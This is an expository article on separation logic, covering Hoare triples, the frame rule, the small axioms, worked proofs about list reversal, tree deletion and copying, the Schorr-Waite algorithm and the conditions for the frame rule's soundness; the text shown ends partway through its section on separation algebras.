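# Separation logic, the frame rule and local reasoning about shared memory

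## Why is it hard to prove anything about programs that share memory?

Separation logic is a formal system for proving that a program does what it should. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed it around 2000 for programs that keep data in shared memory and change it in place. A proof in separation logic about one procedure needs to mention only the memory that the procedure touches. An inference rule called the frame rule then guarantees that everything else stays unchanged. We can similarly ask what a single component depends on and what it leaves unchanged in the neural networks behind today's language models, where all components read from and add to the same vectors of numbers.

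Proofs about shared memory were possible before separation logic, but even very small programs needed long and awkward ones.

### Variables, pointers and the heap

A running program keeps its data in variables and in the heap. Variables such as x and y hold one value each, and the program refers to them by name. The heap is memory that the program reaches through numerical addresses. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), models the variables as a map from names to values (the "store") and the heap as a finite map from addresses to values. The store corresponds roughly to a processor's registers and the heap to its main memory. A pointer is a value that serves as an address, and [x] stands for the contents of the heap cell whose address is the value of x.

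Four commands act on the heap. The table follows an example from Reynolds (2009), in *An Introduction to Separation Logic*.

| Command | Effect | Store afterwards | Heap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | x = 3, y = 4 | empty |
| x := cons(1, 2) | allocates two adjacent cells | x = 37, y = 4 | 37: 1, 38: 2 |
| y := [x] | reads a cell | x = 37, y = 1 | 37: 1, 38: 2 |
| [x + 1] := 3 | writes to a cell | x = 37, y = 1 | 37: 1, 38: 3 |
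| dispose(x + 1) | frees a cell | x = 37, y = 1 | 37: 1 |

The address 37 is arbitrary, because the allocation command may pick any free pair of adjacent cells. If the third command were [x + 2] := 3, it would try to write to address 39, which is not in use, and the program would abort with a memory fault. Reading or freeing a cell that is not in use also causes a memory fault.

Suppose the program now runs y := x. Both variables hold 37, so they are aliases, two names for the same memory cell. If the program then runs [x] := 5, [y] also becomes 5, although y does not appear in that command.

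Proofs about programs use assertions, which are logical statements about the program's state at some point. Turing argued for the correctness of a program in this way in 1949, and Floyd and Hoare built formal systems around assertions in the 1960s, as O'Hearn (2019) recounts in a review article that is also titled *Separation Logic*. The basic statement in Hoare's system is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before command C runs, the postcondition Q holds if and when C finishes. For example,

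    {x = 3}  x := x + 1  {x = 4}

is a true triple. The words "if and when" matter, because a command that runs forever satisfies every postcondition. Separation logic adds one demand, that C must cause no memory fault from any state in which P holds. Reynolds points out a practical benefit: once someone has proved a program's triple, the computer can skip checking for memory faults, so long as the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition.

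### Reversing a list in place

The standard example of the trouble with pointers is a very short program. It works on a linked list, in which each item takes up two adjacent cells. The first holds a value and the second holds the address of the next item, or the special value nil at the end. The program reverses the list that starts at i and leaves the result at j:

    j := nil
    while i ≠ nil do
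        k := [i + 1]     // remember where the rest of the list starts
        [i + 1] := j     // turn this item's link around
        j := i           // the reversed list now starts here
        i := k           // go on to the rest

Each pass through the loop takes the first item off the list at i, points it at the list built so far, and makes it the new head of j. If the list holds the values 1, 2 and 3 in items that start at addresses 10, 20 and 30, the links are in cells 11, 21 and 31 and change as follows.

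| | i | j | Cell 11 | Cell 21 | Cell 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 10 | nil | 20 | 30 | nil |
| After pass 1 | 20 | 10 | nil | 30 | nil |
| After pass 2 | 30 | 20 | nil | 10 | nil |
| After pass 3 | nil | 30 | nil | 10 | 20 |

Following the links from j = 30 at the end gives 3, 2, 1.

To prove that this works for every list, one needs a loop invariant, an assertion that is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves. Let α₀ be the original sequence of values, and let "list α i" mean that following the links from i gives the sequence α and ends in nil. The natural invariant is that i and j hold two lists, α and β, and that reversing α and appending β gives the reverse of the original:

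    ∃α, β.  list α i ∧ list β j ∧ rev(α₀) = rev(α)·β

After pass 1 in the table, for instance, α is 2, 3 and β is 1, so reversing α and then appending β gives 3, 2, 1.

This invariant is too weak, because the program goes wrong if the two lists share any cells. Suppose i = 20 and j = 10, and both items link to the item at 30. The invariant holds, with α = 2, 3 and β = 1, 3. The next pass points 20 at 10, which does no harm, but the one after it points 30 at 20. Now 30 leads to 20, 20 leads to 10, and 10 still leads to 30, so the list at j is circular and represents no finite sequence.

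Such a state never comes up when the program starts from a proper list, but the proof has to rule it out, and the invariant is the only thing the proof knows about the state at the start of a pass. In classical Hoare logic one therefore adds a clause. Let reach(i, k) mean that one can get from i to k by following zero or more links. The new clause is

    ∀k.  reach(i, k) ∧ reach(j, k) ⇒ k = nil

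or, in words, the two lists have nothing in common except nil.

Most programs have other data in memory as well. Suppose that a third list, γ, starts at x, and that the reversal should leave it alone. If x happened to be 20 in the table above, the list at x would be 2, 3 before the reversal and 2, 1 after it. The invariant has to exclude this too, so it grows by two more parts:

    list γ x  ∧  ∀k.  reach(x, k) ∧ (reach(i, k) ∨ reach(j, k)) ⇒ k = nil

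The program never mentions x. The proof has to carry x through every pass anyway.

Two lists need one condition of this kind, and three lists need three (the last clause combines two of them). If no two lists may share cells, n lists need n(n − 1)/2 conditions, or 45 for ten lists. A proof about the reversal alone needs fewer, two for each list that the reversal leaves unchanged, because those lists may share cells with each other. But a program that reverses one list usually goes on to change others, and then the conditions between those lists matter too.

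The conditions are also tedious to maintain. Each pass changes a single link, but what a list can reach depends on chains of links of any length, so after every write we must work out again what each list can reach. Reynolds judged that this reasoning scales poorly even in this trivial program, where the lists share nothing. Programs that deliberately share some structures need even more delicate conditions.

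### The rule of constancy

Hoare logic does have a way to leave bystanders out of a proof, as long as the bystanders are plain variables. It is the rule of constancy, which some authors call the invariance axiom, as a footnote in *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II* (2013) explains. The rule is:

    from    {P} C {Q}
    infer   {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}

    provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs in R

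So from {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} we can infer {x = 3 ∧ y = 7} x := x + 1 {x = 4 ∧ y = 7}. The first triple is only about x, and the rule lets us add y = 7 to the precondition and postcondition without further proof.

This works because a command can change a variable only by assigning to it, and its text shows every assignment. Different names also always stand for different variables, so an assignment to x cannot alter y. If R mentions none of the variables that C assigns to, then running C cannot change whether R is true. Reynolds calls the rule vital for scalability because it lets us prove a small fact about a command once and then use it in any larger program.

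With a heap, the second reason fails. Write x ↦ 4 for "the cell at address x holds 4", and x ↦ – for "the cell at address x holds something". The following triple is true:

    {x ↦ –}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4}

The command [x] := 4 assigns to no variable. It changes a heap cell, and x itself still holds the same address afterwards. So the proviso is met whatever R is, and the rule of constancy would allow one to add y ↦ 3 to both sides:

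    {x ↦ – ∧ y ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

This is false when x = y. Let both variables hold 37, and let cell 37 hold 3. The precondition is true. After the command, cell 37 holds 4, and y ↦ 3 is no longer true. (In separation logic the arrow has a stricter meaning, that the heap consists of that one cell and nothing else. On that reading the precondition can be true only if x = y, so the triple fails in every case it covers.)

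Adding x ≠ y to the precondition fixes this example. For two whole data structures, the corresponding fix is to state that they share no cells, as the reach clause does in the list reversal.

Another repair is to treat the heap as a set of variables. *Proving Pointer Programs in Hoare Logic* (Bornat, 2000) treats each field name, such as the "next" field of a list item, as one large array indexed by pointers. Writing to the next field of one item is then an assignment to the array "next". This makes the rule of constancy sound again but removes most of its use, because every assertion about a link in any list mentions "next", and the proviso rules out all of them. For each one, the proof has to settle whether its pointer equals the one that the program wrote through. Bornat judges proofs about pointers in Hoare logic to be possible but difficult.

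### The frame problem

The difficulty of stating what does not change was known in artificial intelligence before this work on pointers. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to describe actions in logic so that a machine could prove that a plan would reach its goal. In one of their plans, a person looks up someone's number in the telephone book and then dials it. Their axioms implied that the caller would know the number after looking it up, but not that the caller would still have a telephone or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add these facts by hand to complete the proof. They noted that with n actions and m changeable facts, one might have to write mn such statements, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

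Statements of this kind are called frame axioms. In *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*, O'Hearn (2012) traces the term to an analogy with animation, where the moving parts of a scene go on top of a frame that stays the same.

The primer also shows how frame axioms get into the specification of an ordinary procedure. The procedure frees all the memory of a binary tree by calling itself on the left subtree, then on the right subtree, and then freeing the root. A first specification in the old style might be that if p points to a tree, then every node reachable from p is free at the end. This is true but too weak to prove the procedure correct, because it leaves open what happens to nodes outside the tree. It allows the call on the left subtree to free part of the right subtree or tie it into a loop, and then the second call would not have a proper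 tree. To rule this out, one has to add that every cell in use that p cannot reach keeps its contents, and that every cell not in use stays that way. With these additions, the specification is mostly about memory that the procedure never touches.

According to O'Hearn, the older methods can in principle prove the same things as separation logic, but less simply and directly. The frame rule removes the need to write frame axioms into specifications. Its name is a homage to the frame problem.

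### Early history

The central idea goes back to Rod Burstall, who in 1972 published proofs about programs that alter data structures. Burstall described memory with "distinct nonrepeating tree systems", whose notation already expressed that the structures were separate, so Burstall didn't need extra clauses to say so. Reynolds took up the idea in a talk in Cambridge in September 1999. *Reasoning About Shared Mutable Data Structure* (Reynolds, 1999) presented an "independent conjunction" of two assertions, which holds only if both are true and they depend on distinct areas of storage. It included proofs about singly and doubly linked lists. The conjunction survived under the later name of separating conjunction, but the version of Hoare logic around it was abandoned, and Reynolds later called that logic flawed.

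Reynolds soon developed a better version, and Ishtiaq and O'Hearn found the same logic independently. It was intuitionistic, which here means that an assertion true of one part of memory remains true when more memory is added. No assertion in such a logic can therefore express that a cell is gone. This suits languages with garbage collection, where programs never free memory themselves, but not languages with a command like dispose.

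The solution came from a more abstract logic, the logic of bunched implications, which O'Hearn and David Pym published in 1999. It is a logic of resources with two kinds of "and". One is the ordinary kind, and the other divides the available resources between its two halves. In *BI as an Assertion Language for Mutable Data Structures* (2001), O'Hearn and Ishtiaq found that Reynolds's logic was a special case, with memory as the resource. They also gave a classical version, in which adding memory can make a true assertion false. This version can handle explicit freeing of memory, and it is more expressive because one can translate the intuitionistic logic into it. Reynolds added arithmetic on addresses in the same year.

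Also in 2001, O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang published the paper in which, according to O'Hearn's review, the logic for sequential programs reached maturity. The abstract of their talk on the same work, *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*, presents a rule for introducing frame axioms, so that facts about memory a program does not access follow automatically. The paper also contains O'Hearn's principle of local reasoning. To understand how a program works, it should be enough to reason about the cells it actually accesses, and "the value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged."

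## How does a proof in separation logic work?

In separation logic, an assertion describes a store and a heap, and the heap may be any portion of the program's memory (O'Hearn calls such a portion a heaplet). A proof can therefore leave out the memory that a procedure never touches.

### Assertions about part of the heap

Separation logic keeps the usual logical connectives and adds four forms of assertion.

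| Assertion | True of a heap when |
|---|---|
| emp | the heap has no cells |
| x ↦ v | the heap consists of one cell, whose address is the value of x and whose content is v |
| P * Q | the heap splits into two parts with no address in common, P is true of one part and Q of the other |
| P −* Q | adding any separate heap of which P is true gives a heap of which Q is true |

The third form is the separating conjunction, which can be read as "P and separately Q". The ordinary conjunction P ∧ Q is true of a heap when P and Q are both true of that same heap, which is not split.

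O'Hearn illustrates this with two cells that point to each other. In his example, x = 10 and y = 42, cell 10 holds 42, and cell 42 holds 10.

| Assertion | True of this heap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x ↦ y * y ↦ x | yes | cell 10 satisfies the left side and cell 42 the right side |
| x ↦ y | no | the heap has a second cell |
| x ↦ y ∧ y ↦ x | no | each side requires a heap with only one cell |
| x ↦ y * true | yes | cell 10 satisfies the left side, and "true" holds of whatever is left over |
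| x ↦ y * x ↦ y | no | both parts would need cell 10 |

The last assertion is false of every heap, and so is x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1. Each side of the latter is true only of a part of the heap that consists of the cell at x, but the two parts may not have an address in common, so no heap can be split this way. By contrast, x ↦ 1 ∧ x ↦ 1 is equivalent to x ↦ 1.

For the same reason, x ↦ v * y ↦ w implies that x ≠ y. The star thus replaces the reachability conditions in the older proofs. For the list reversal, list α i * list β j * list γ x is enough to keep the three lists separate. Separating n structures takes n − 1 stars instead of n(n − 1)/2 conditions.

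The star is commutative and associative, and P * emp is equivalent to P. But two laws of ordinary conjunction fail for it. P does not always imply P * P (x ↦ 1 is a counterexample), and P * Q does not always imply P, because P may be false of the larger heap. A proof therefore cannot count a cell twice or silently drop one.

The star splits only the heap. Both parts use the same store, so (x = y) * (x = y) is equivalent to x = y. The formula x ↦ 1 * ¬(x ↦ 1) can be true because the negation is about a different part of the heap from the one that x ↦ 1 describes.

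The separating implication P −* Q, which many people call the "magic wand", describes a heap with a gap in it. Take the two-cell heap above and remove cell 10. The remaining heap, in which cell 42 holds 10, satisfies

    (x ↦ y)  −*  (x ↦ y * y ↦ x)

because putting back a cell 10 that holds 42 restores the original. Now put back a cell 10 that holds 9 instead. The result satisfies

    x ↦ 9  *  ((x ↦ y)  −*  (x ↦ y * y ↦ x))

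This describes a heap that is one write away from the two-cell loop. Once the program changes the 9 to y, the right-hand side is true of the whole heap. The law that P * (P −* Q) implies Q resembles modus ponens.

### The small axioms

O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang (2001), in *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures*, gave each heap command an axiom that mentions only the cells the command accesses. They called these the small axioms. In slightly simplified form, with one cell per allocation, they are:

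    write       {x ↦ –}   [x] := v       {x ↦ v}
    read        {x ↦ v}   y := [x]       {y = v ∧ x ↦ v}
    allocate    {emp}     x := cons(v)   {x ↦ v}
    free        {x ↦ –}   dispose(x)     {emp}

Here x and y are different variables, and v does not mention the variable that the command assigns to. The full axioms also cover commands such as x := [x], which overwrites the address it has just used. They do this by giving the old value a name:

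    {x = m ∧ x ↦ n}  x := [x]  {x = n ∧ m ↦ n}

Each axiom describes all of the heap that its command needs. The write axiom starts with a single cell and ends with the same cell holding the written value v. The axiom for freeing starts with one cell and ends with none. The preconditions also rule out memory faults. For example, the proof fails if a program runs dispose(x) twice in a row, because the first command leaves emp and the second needs x ↦ –.

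According to O'Hearn, these axioms can shock people seeing them for the first time, because they look too simple compared with the earlier methods.

### The frame rule

The frame rule extends a triple about a few cells to a larger heap:

    from    {P} C {Q}
    infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}

    provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs in R

This is the rule of constancy with * in place of ∧. In the example where the older rule failed, the precondition becomes x ↦ – * y ↦ 3, which is false whenever x = y, so the triple does not cover that case. The rule is sound because a command that needed a cell outside P would cause a memory fault when run without it, and {P} C {Q} excludes faults.

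The proviso is necessary because the star does not separate variables. Suppose y = 5, cell z holds 5, and the program reads the value 1 from cell x into y. Without the proviso, R could be z ↦ y. The read doesn't change cell z, but z ↦ y becomes false because y is now 1. Allocations, reads and ordinary assignments all assign to a variable, but writing to a cell or freeing one does not, so R can be anything for those two commands.

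O'Hearn considers such side conditions inelegant and says they arise because Hoare logic treats names and storage as the same thing. Languages like C and Java distinguish the two, and proof tools for them do not need these side conditions.

The general rule for a write now takes one step:

    {x ↦ –}      [x] := v  {x ↦ v}          small axiom
    {x ↦ – * R}  [x] := v  {x ↦ v * R}      frame rule

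Two uses of it prove a program that builds the two-cell loop:

    {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0}
    [x] := y
    {x ↦ y * y ↦ 0}          // R is y ↦ 0
    [y] := x
    {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}          // R is x ↦ y

Each write changes one part of the assertion and leaves the other part as it was, just as it does in memory.

One can also work backwards from a desired postcondition Q. Choosing (x ↦ v) −* Q as R gives the postcondition x ↦ v * ((x ↦ v) −* Q), which implies Q by the law above. The result is

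    {x ↦ – * ((x ↦ v) −* Q)}  [x] := v  {Q}

Its precondition is the weakest one that guarantees Q after the write. x must be the address of a cell in use, and Q must become true once that cell holds v.

Because this works for any Q, the one-cell axiom leaves out nothing about what a write does. In a doctoral thesis, Yang proved a similar result for all the basic commands. O'Hearn explains that the small axioms, together with the frame rule and three older rules from Hoare logic, are enough to derive every true triple about these commands. The first of the three, the rule of consequence, lets a proof strengthen a precondition and weaken a postcondition. The other two let a proof substitute for variables and put "there exists" in front of names it introduced. The result assumes that one can tell which implications between assertions are true, which can be the hard part.

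### Deleting a tree

Deleting a binary tree shows how the frame rule applies to a whole procedure. Suppose each node is two adjacent cells holding the addresses of its left and right subtrees, and nil stands for an empty tree. The variables i and j are local, so each call has its own.

    deletetree(p):
        if p ≠ nil then
            i := [p]
            j := [p + 1]
            deletetree(i)
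            deletetree(j)
            dispose(p)
            dispose(p + 1)

The specification needs a predicate for trees. Let p ↦ x, y be short for p ↦ x * p + 1 ↦ y. Then

    tree(p)  =  if p = nil then emp
                else ∃x, y.  p ↦ x, y  *  tree(x)  *  tree(y)

The star after p ↦ x, y keeps the root out of both subtrees, so the tree contains no cycles. The star between the subtrees keeps them from sharing nodes. Since an empty tree takes up no memory, tree(p) is true only of a heap that contains exactly the tree's cells.

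The specification is

    {tree(p)}  deletetree(p)  {emp}

The postcondition does not mean that the computer's whole memory is empty. It means that nothing remains of the heap that the precondition described.

To prove a recursive procedure correct in Hoare logic, one assumes that the recursive calls meet the specification and shows that the body does too. If p is nil, tree(p) is the same as emp and there is nothing to do. Otherwise the proof is as follows, where x and y are the two addresses in the root.

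    {tree(p) ∧ p ≠ nil}
    {p ↦ x, y * tree(x) * tree(y)}      // definition of tree
    i := [p]
    {p ↦ i, y * tree(i) * tree(y)}      // i is now equal to x
    j := [p + 1]
    {p ↦ i, j * tree(i) * tree(j)}      // j is now equal to y
    deletetree(i)
    {p ↦ i, j * emp * tree(j)}          // the left subtree is gone
    {p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}                // emp adds nothing
    deletetree(j)
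    {p ↦ i, j * emp}                    // the right subtree is gone
    {p ↦ i, j}
    dispose(p)
    {p + 1 ↦ j}                         // one cell of the root is left
    dispose(p + 1)
    {emp}

The assumption about the inner calls does not fit the first call directly. Its precondition is a tree and nothing else, but at that point the heap also contains the root and the right subtree. The frame rule closes the gap:

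    {tree(p)}  deletetree(p)  {emp}
        assumption

    {tree(i)}  deletetree(i)  {emp}
        with i in place of p

    {tree(i) * p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}  deletetree(i)  {emp * p ↦ i, j * tree(j)}
        frame rule, where R is p ↦ i, j * tree(j)

The proviso holds because the call changes only its own local variables, not the caller's p, i and j. So the first call leaves the right subtree and the root unchanged, although the specification of deletetree mentions neither. The right subtree therefore still satisfies tree(j), the precondition of the second call.

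As a concrete case, take a root at address 10 with one child at 20 and another at 30. Cells 10 and 11 hold 20 and 30, and the other four cells hold nil. The footprint and the frame of each step are then:

| Step | Footprint | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| deletetree(i) | tree(i), cells 20 and 21 | p ↦ i, j * tree(j), cells 10, 11, 30 and 31 |
| deletetree(j) | tree(j), cells 30 and 31 | p ↦ i, j, cells 10 and 11 |
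| dispose(p) | cell 10 | cell 11 |
| dispose(p + 1) | cell 11 | emp |

The two recursive calls have separate footprints, so they could even run at the same time.

If there were no frame rule, the specification would need the frame axioms described earlier. O'Hearn writes them out in traditional Hoare logic, where tree(p) means only that p points to a tree somewhere in memory:

    {tree(p) ∧ reach(p, n)
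     ∧ ¬reach(p, m) ∧ allocated(m) ∧ m.f = v
     ∧ ¬allocated(q)}

    deletetree(p)

    {¬allocated(n)
     ∧ ¬reach(p, m) ∧ allocated(m) ∧ m.f = v
     ∧ ¬allocated(q)}

In this version, n stands for any node in the tree, m for any node in use outside the tree, f for any field of m, and q for any address not in use. The last two lines of each assertion are the frame axioms.

The proof would also get longer, because at the first call one would have to show that i cannot reach the root or any node of the right subtree, infer that these nodes keep their contents, and conclude from this that j still points to a tree. O'Hearn describes the long specification as complicated but does not vouch for its correctness.

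### Copying a tree

A predicate for the shape of a tree was enough to specify deletion, because deletion leaves no structure to describe. The specification of a procedure that copies a tree should also cover the tree's contents. Otherwise, a procedure that swapped some branches while copying would satisfy it.

Reynolds uses values from the programming language Lisp. Each value τ is either an atom, such as a number, or a pair (τ₁ · τ₂) of two smaller values. The assertion tree τ (i) means that i is the root of a tree that represents τ:

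    tree a (i)            =  emp ∧ i = a
    tree (τ₁ · τ₂) (i)    =  ∃i₁, i₂.  i ↦ i₁, i₂  *  tree τ₁ (i₁)  *  tree τ₂ (i₂)

The procedure copytree copies the structure at i and puts the address of the copy in j:

    copytree(i; j):
        if i is an atom then
            j := i
        else
            i₁ := [i]
            i₂ := [i + 1]
            copytree(i₁; j₁)
            copytree(i₂; j₂)
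            j := cons(j₁, j₂)

Its specification is that the original is still there at the end and that a separate copy exists beside it:

    {tree τ (i)}  copytree(i; j)  {tree τ (i) * tree τ (j)}

The proof follows the same pattern as deletion. When τ is a pair, the assertion before the first call is

    i ↦ i₁, i₂ * tree τ₁ (i₁) * tree τ₂ (i₂)

The footprint of the first call is tree τ₁ (i₁), and the frame is the root and the second subtree. The call adds tree τ₁ (j₁). For the second call, the footprint is tree τ₂ (i₂), and the frame is the root, the first subtree and its new copy. The call adds tree τ₂ (j₂). Finally, the allocation adds j ↦ j₁, j₂, which joins the two copies into a tree for τ.

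### Where framing stops helping

The procedure copytree never writes to the original, so it also works when parts of the original share nodes. Such a structure is a directed acyclic graph, or dag: several pointers may lead to the same node, but no path leads back to its starting point. Reynolds defines dags by changing two things in the definition of a tree:

    dag a (i)             =  i = a
    dag (τ₁ · τ₂) (i)     =  ∃i₁, i₂.  i ↦ i₁, i₂  *  (dag τ₁ (i₁) ∧ dag τ₂ (i₂))

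The ∧ lets the two halves overlap. Both halves must be true of the same heap, even if each uses only part of it, so a dag assertion has to stay true when the heap has extra cells. The definition for atoms therefore no longer contains emp.

The natural specification is

    {dag τ (i)}  copytree(i; j)  {dag τ (i) * tree τ (j)}

The program satisfies it, but the earlier proof breaks down at the first recursive call. There the heap satisfies

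    i ↦ i₁, i₂  *  (dag τ₁ (i₁) ∧ dag τ₂ (i₂))

The frame rule can carry the second half past the call only if a star joins the two dags. Here only an ∧ joins them, and a star would be false if the dags share nodes.

The specification is too weak, so a cleverer use of the rules would not help. It guarantees that i₁ still represents τ₁ after the call, but not that the arrangement of cells stays the same. Reynolds gives a counterexample with τ₁ = ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)) and τ₂ = (5 · 6), where both structures share a single copy of the pair (5 · 6) in memory. With the made-up addresses i₁ = 10 and i₂ = 30, the specification would allow the following change.

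| | Cells 10, 11 | Cells 20, 21 | Cells 30, 31 | Value at i₁ | Value at i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 20, 30 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)) | (5 · 6) |
| After the call | 30, 20 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)) | (3 · 4) |

The two pairs have swapped places, and the pointers in cells 10 and 11 have changed to match. Following i₁ still leads to the same value as before. But i₂ now leads to (3 · 4), so the second recursive call would copy the wrong pair. The real copytree doesn't swap the pairs, but the proof may use only what the specification guarantees about the inner call.

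The specification for trees would allow the same rearrangement, but it does no harm there because the star guarantees that the second subtree uses none of the rearranged cells.

Reynolds's repair is to add an assertion variable, A, which stands for any assertion about the heap before the call:

    {A ∧ dag τ (i)}  copytree(i; j)  {A * tree τ (j)}

Whatever was true of the old heap is still true of it afterwards, and the copy is separate from it. Since A can be an exact description of every cell, this excludes the trade of places. Reynolds gives the step for the first recursive call and leaves the rest of the proof to the reader. For a pair, it can go like this:

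    {A ∧ dag τ₁ (i₁) ∧ dag τ₂ (i₂)}
    copytree(i₁; j₁)
    {(A ∧ dag τ₂ (i₂)) * tree τ₁ (j₁)}
    copytree(i₂; j₂)
    {A * tree τ₁ (j₁) * tree τ₂ (j₂)}
    j := cons(j₁, j₂)
    {A * tree τ (j)}

At the first call, the proof substitutes A ∧ dag τ₂ (i₂) for the assertion variable, which preserves the assertion about the second dag across the call. At the second call, it substitutes A alone. The frame rule is still needed there to preserve tree τ₁ (j₁), the copy that the first call made.

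The repair is short, but it brings back a clause in the specification about what stays the same, which the frame rule was meant to remove. It also requires the procedure to leave the old structure unchanged, so it does not work for a procedure that marks every node it visits. *The Ramification Rule of Separation Logic* contains a proof of such a procedure for trees, in which the frame rule shows that the call marking the left subtree leaves the unmarked right subtree unchanged. In a dag, marking the left half also marks any nodes that it shares with the right half, so the right half cannot serve as a frame.

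### The Schorr-Waite algorithm

The standard test for this kind of sharing is the Schorr-Waite algorithm, which marks every node reachable from a given root in a graph. The graph may contain shared nodes and cycles. An ordinary depth-first search uses a stack to remember its way back, but Schorr-Waite saves that memory by reversing pointers in the graph as it descends and restoring them as it returns. Bornat called it "the first mountain that any formalism for pointer aliasing should climb", a remark Pereira quotes at the head of a later proof in *Schorr-Waite algorithm*.

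In *An example of local reasoning in BI pointer logic*, Yang (2001) proved the algorithm correct in separation logic. The specification covers only the nodes reachable from the root, and the frame rule guarantees that the others are unchanged. To express that the algorithm restores every pointer, Yang uses a spanning tree, which follows pointers from the root to every node and records where the pointers lead. If the same spanning tree fits the graph before and after the algorithm runs, every pointer has been restored.

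Each pass through the algorithm's main loop changes a single node, and Yang's proof begins with a triple about that node alone. A node has four fields: a left link, a right link, a flag for which link is currently reversed, and the mark. Let t point to the current node and p to the previous one. When t reaches an unmarked node, the triple is essentially

    {T ↦ L, R, c, false  ∧  p = P  ∧  t = T}
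    loop body
    {T ↦ P, R, false, true  ∧  p = T  ∧  t = L}

The node is now marked, its left link points back to P, and the search moves on to L. The capital letters stand for the starting values, so that the frame can refer to them without mentioning the variables p and t, which the loop changes.

The rest of the graph cannot be a frame in the simple sense, because the loop invariant relates this node to all the others. Yang therefore uses the separating implication, as in the backward rule for a write. The frame is

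    (T ↦ P, R, false, true)  −*  Inv

where Inv is the loop invariant for the new state. After the loop body has run, the changed node fills the gap and Inv is true of the whole graph. What remains is to show that the old invariant implies this precondition, or in other words that changing this one node in this way preserves the invariant.

The invariant itself contains a separating implication:

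    reversed path  *  (restored path  −*  the graph has its original spanning tree)

Removing the nodes whose pointers are reversed and putting them back with their pointers restored would give the graph its original spanning tree again.

Yang concluded that local reasoning makes the formal proof only as complicated as an informal argument. This fairly describes the triples about single nodes, which are short and follow the code line by line, but it fits the remaining implications less well. Reynolds counted thirteen assertions in the proof that Yang had justified by going back to the meaning of the formulas. They did not seem to follow from any known inference rules and were far too specific to be axioms. Reynolds, who had tried to verify this kind of graph traversal before, still admired how compactly the invariant described the marked and unmarked parts of the graph.

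O'Hearn has cautioned that proofs can become complicated for graph algorithms with significant sharing, and that no formalism makes it easy to prove programs that are hard to understand. But the technique in Yang's proof was reusable. According to O'Hearn's review, Hobor and Villard later turned assertions of the form A * (B −* C) into a general principle for updating shared structures. They used it to prove programs on graphs, dags and lists that overlay trees, as well as the copying algorithm in Cheney's garbage collector.

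## What must be true of a program for the frame rule to hold?

The frame rule does not hold for every command. A command that set every cell in memory to 0 would break the rule by overwriting cells that the frame describes. In *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning*, Yang and O'Hearn (2002) proved the rule sound for the commands of separation logic. Their proof depends on how those commands behave when the heap gets larger.

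### Safety monotonicity and the frame property

Call a command safe on a heap if none of its runs from that heap causes a memory fault, and write h₀ · h₁ for the union of two heaps that have no address in common. The commands for reading, writing, allocating and freeing all have two properties:

- **Safety monotonicity.** If a command is safe on a heap, it is safe on every larger heap.
- **The frame property.** If a command is safe on h₀, and a run on h₀ · h₁ ends in the heap h′, then h′ = h₀′ · h₁ for some h₀′ that the command could also have produced from h₀ alone.

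For example, let x = 37 and run [x] := 4. On a heap with only cell 37, the command is safe and leaves 4 in that cell. If the heap also has a cell 50 containing 8, the command still leaves 4 in cell 37 and does not change cell 50.

To prove the frame rule sound, suppose that {P} C {Q} is true, that C does not assign to any variable in R, and that C starts in a state that satisfies P * R.

1. By the definition of the star, the heap splits into a part h₀ that satisfies P and a part h₁ that satisfies R.
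2. The triple implies that C is safe on h₀. By safety monotonicity, C is also safe on h₀ · h₁.
3. Suppose C finishes with the heap h′. By the frame property, h′ = h₀′ · h₁, and C could have gone from h₀ to h₀′.
4. The triple therefore implies that h₀′ satisfies Q.
5. The heap h₁ is the same as before, and so are the variables in R, so h₁ still satisfies R.
6. Together, h₀′ and h₁ satisfy Q * R.

Steps 2 and 3 work only because a triple rules out memory faults. Suppose a triple tolerated faults in the way it tolerates runs that never finish. Then {emp} [x] := 4 {emp} would be true, since the command always faults on an empty heap and never reaches a final state that could violate the postcondition. The frame rule would turn it into

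    {x ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 3}

which is false. Ruling out faults has a side effect that surprises people who know Hoare logic. There, {true} C {true} holds for every command. In separation logic it means that C never faults on any heap, and most commands that use the heap fail that test.

Reynolds adds the property that if a program always finishes without faulting on some heap, it also always finishes on any larger heap that contains it. With this property, the frame rule is also sound for triples that guarantee termination.

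The two properties are also necessary. Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang (2007), in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, point out that a command has both of them exactly when the frame rule is sound for it. We can show necessity, ignoring variables, by choosing assertions that are as specific as possible. Let P be true only of h₀, a heap on which C is safe. Let Q be true of exactly the heaps that C can produce from h₀, and let R be true only of h₁. Then {P} C {Q} is true. If the frame rule is sound, {P * R} C {Q * R} is also true, so C is safe on h₀ · h₁ and each final heap consists of h₁ and a possible outcome from h₀.

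Yang and O'Hearn also proved that the rule is, "in a sense", complete. If all we know about a procedure is that it has both properties and satisfies a certain triple, the frame rule and a few ordinary rules let us derive every other triple that must then be true of it. For instance, from {emp} C {emp} we can derive {R} C {R} for every R whose variables C does not modify. Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, prove a general version with four rules: the frame rule, the rule of consequence, and two rules that join triples about the same command with "or" and with "and". A caller who has only a procedure's specification can therefore use these rules to derive everything that follows from it, though the specification itself may leave something out, as the one for copying trees did.

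### Separation algebras and the locality condition

The soundness proof uses very little about heaps. It needs states that can combine when they are separate, and commands that respect the combination. Calcagno and colleagues therefore replaced heaps with any set of states that has a suitable operation •, and called the result a separation algebra. The operation is partial, which means that s • t has a value only if s and t count as separate. It must also meet these conditions:

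- The order and grouping of the states make no difference.
- There is an empty state u, and s • u = s for every s.
- If s • t = s • t′, then t = t′. In other words, removing s from a state leaves only one possible remainder.

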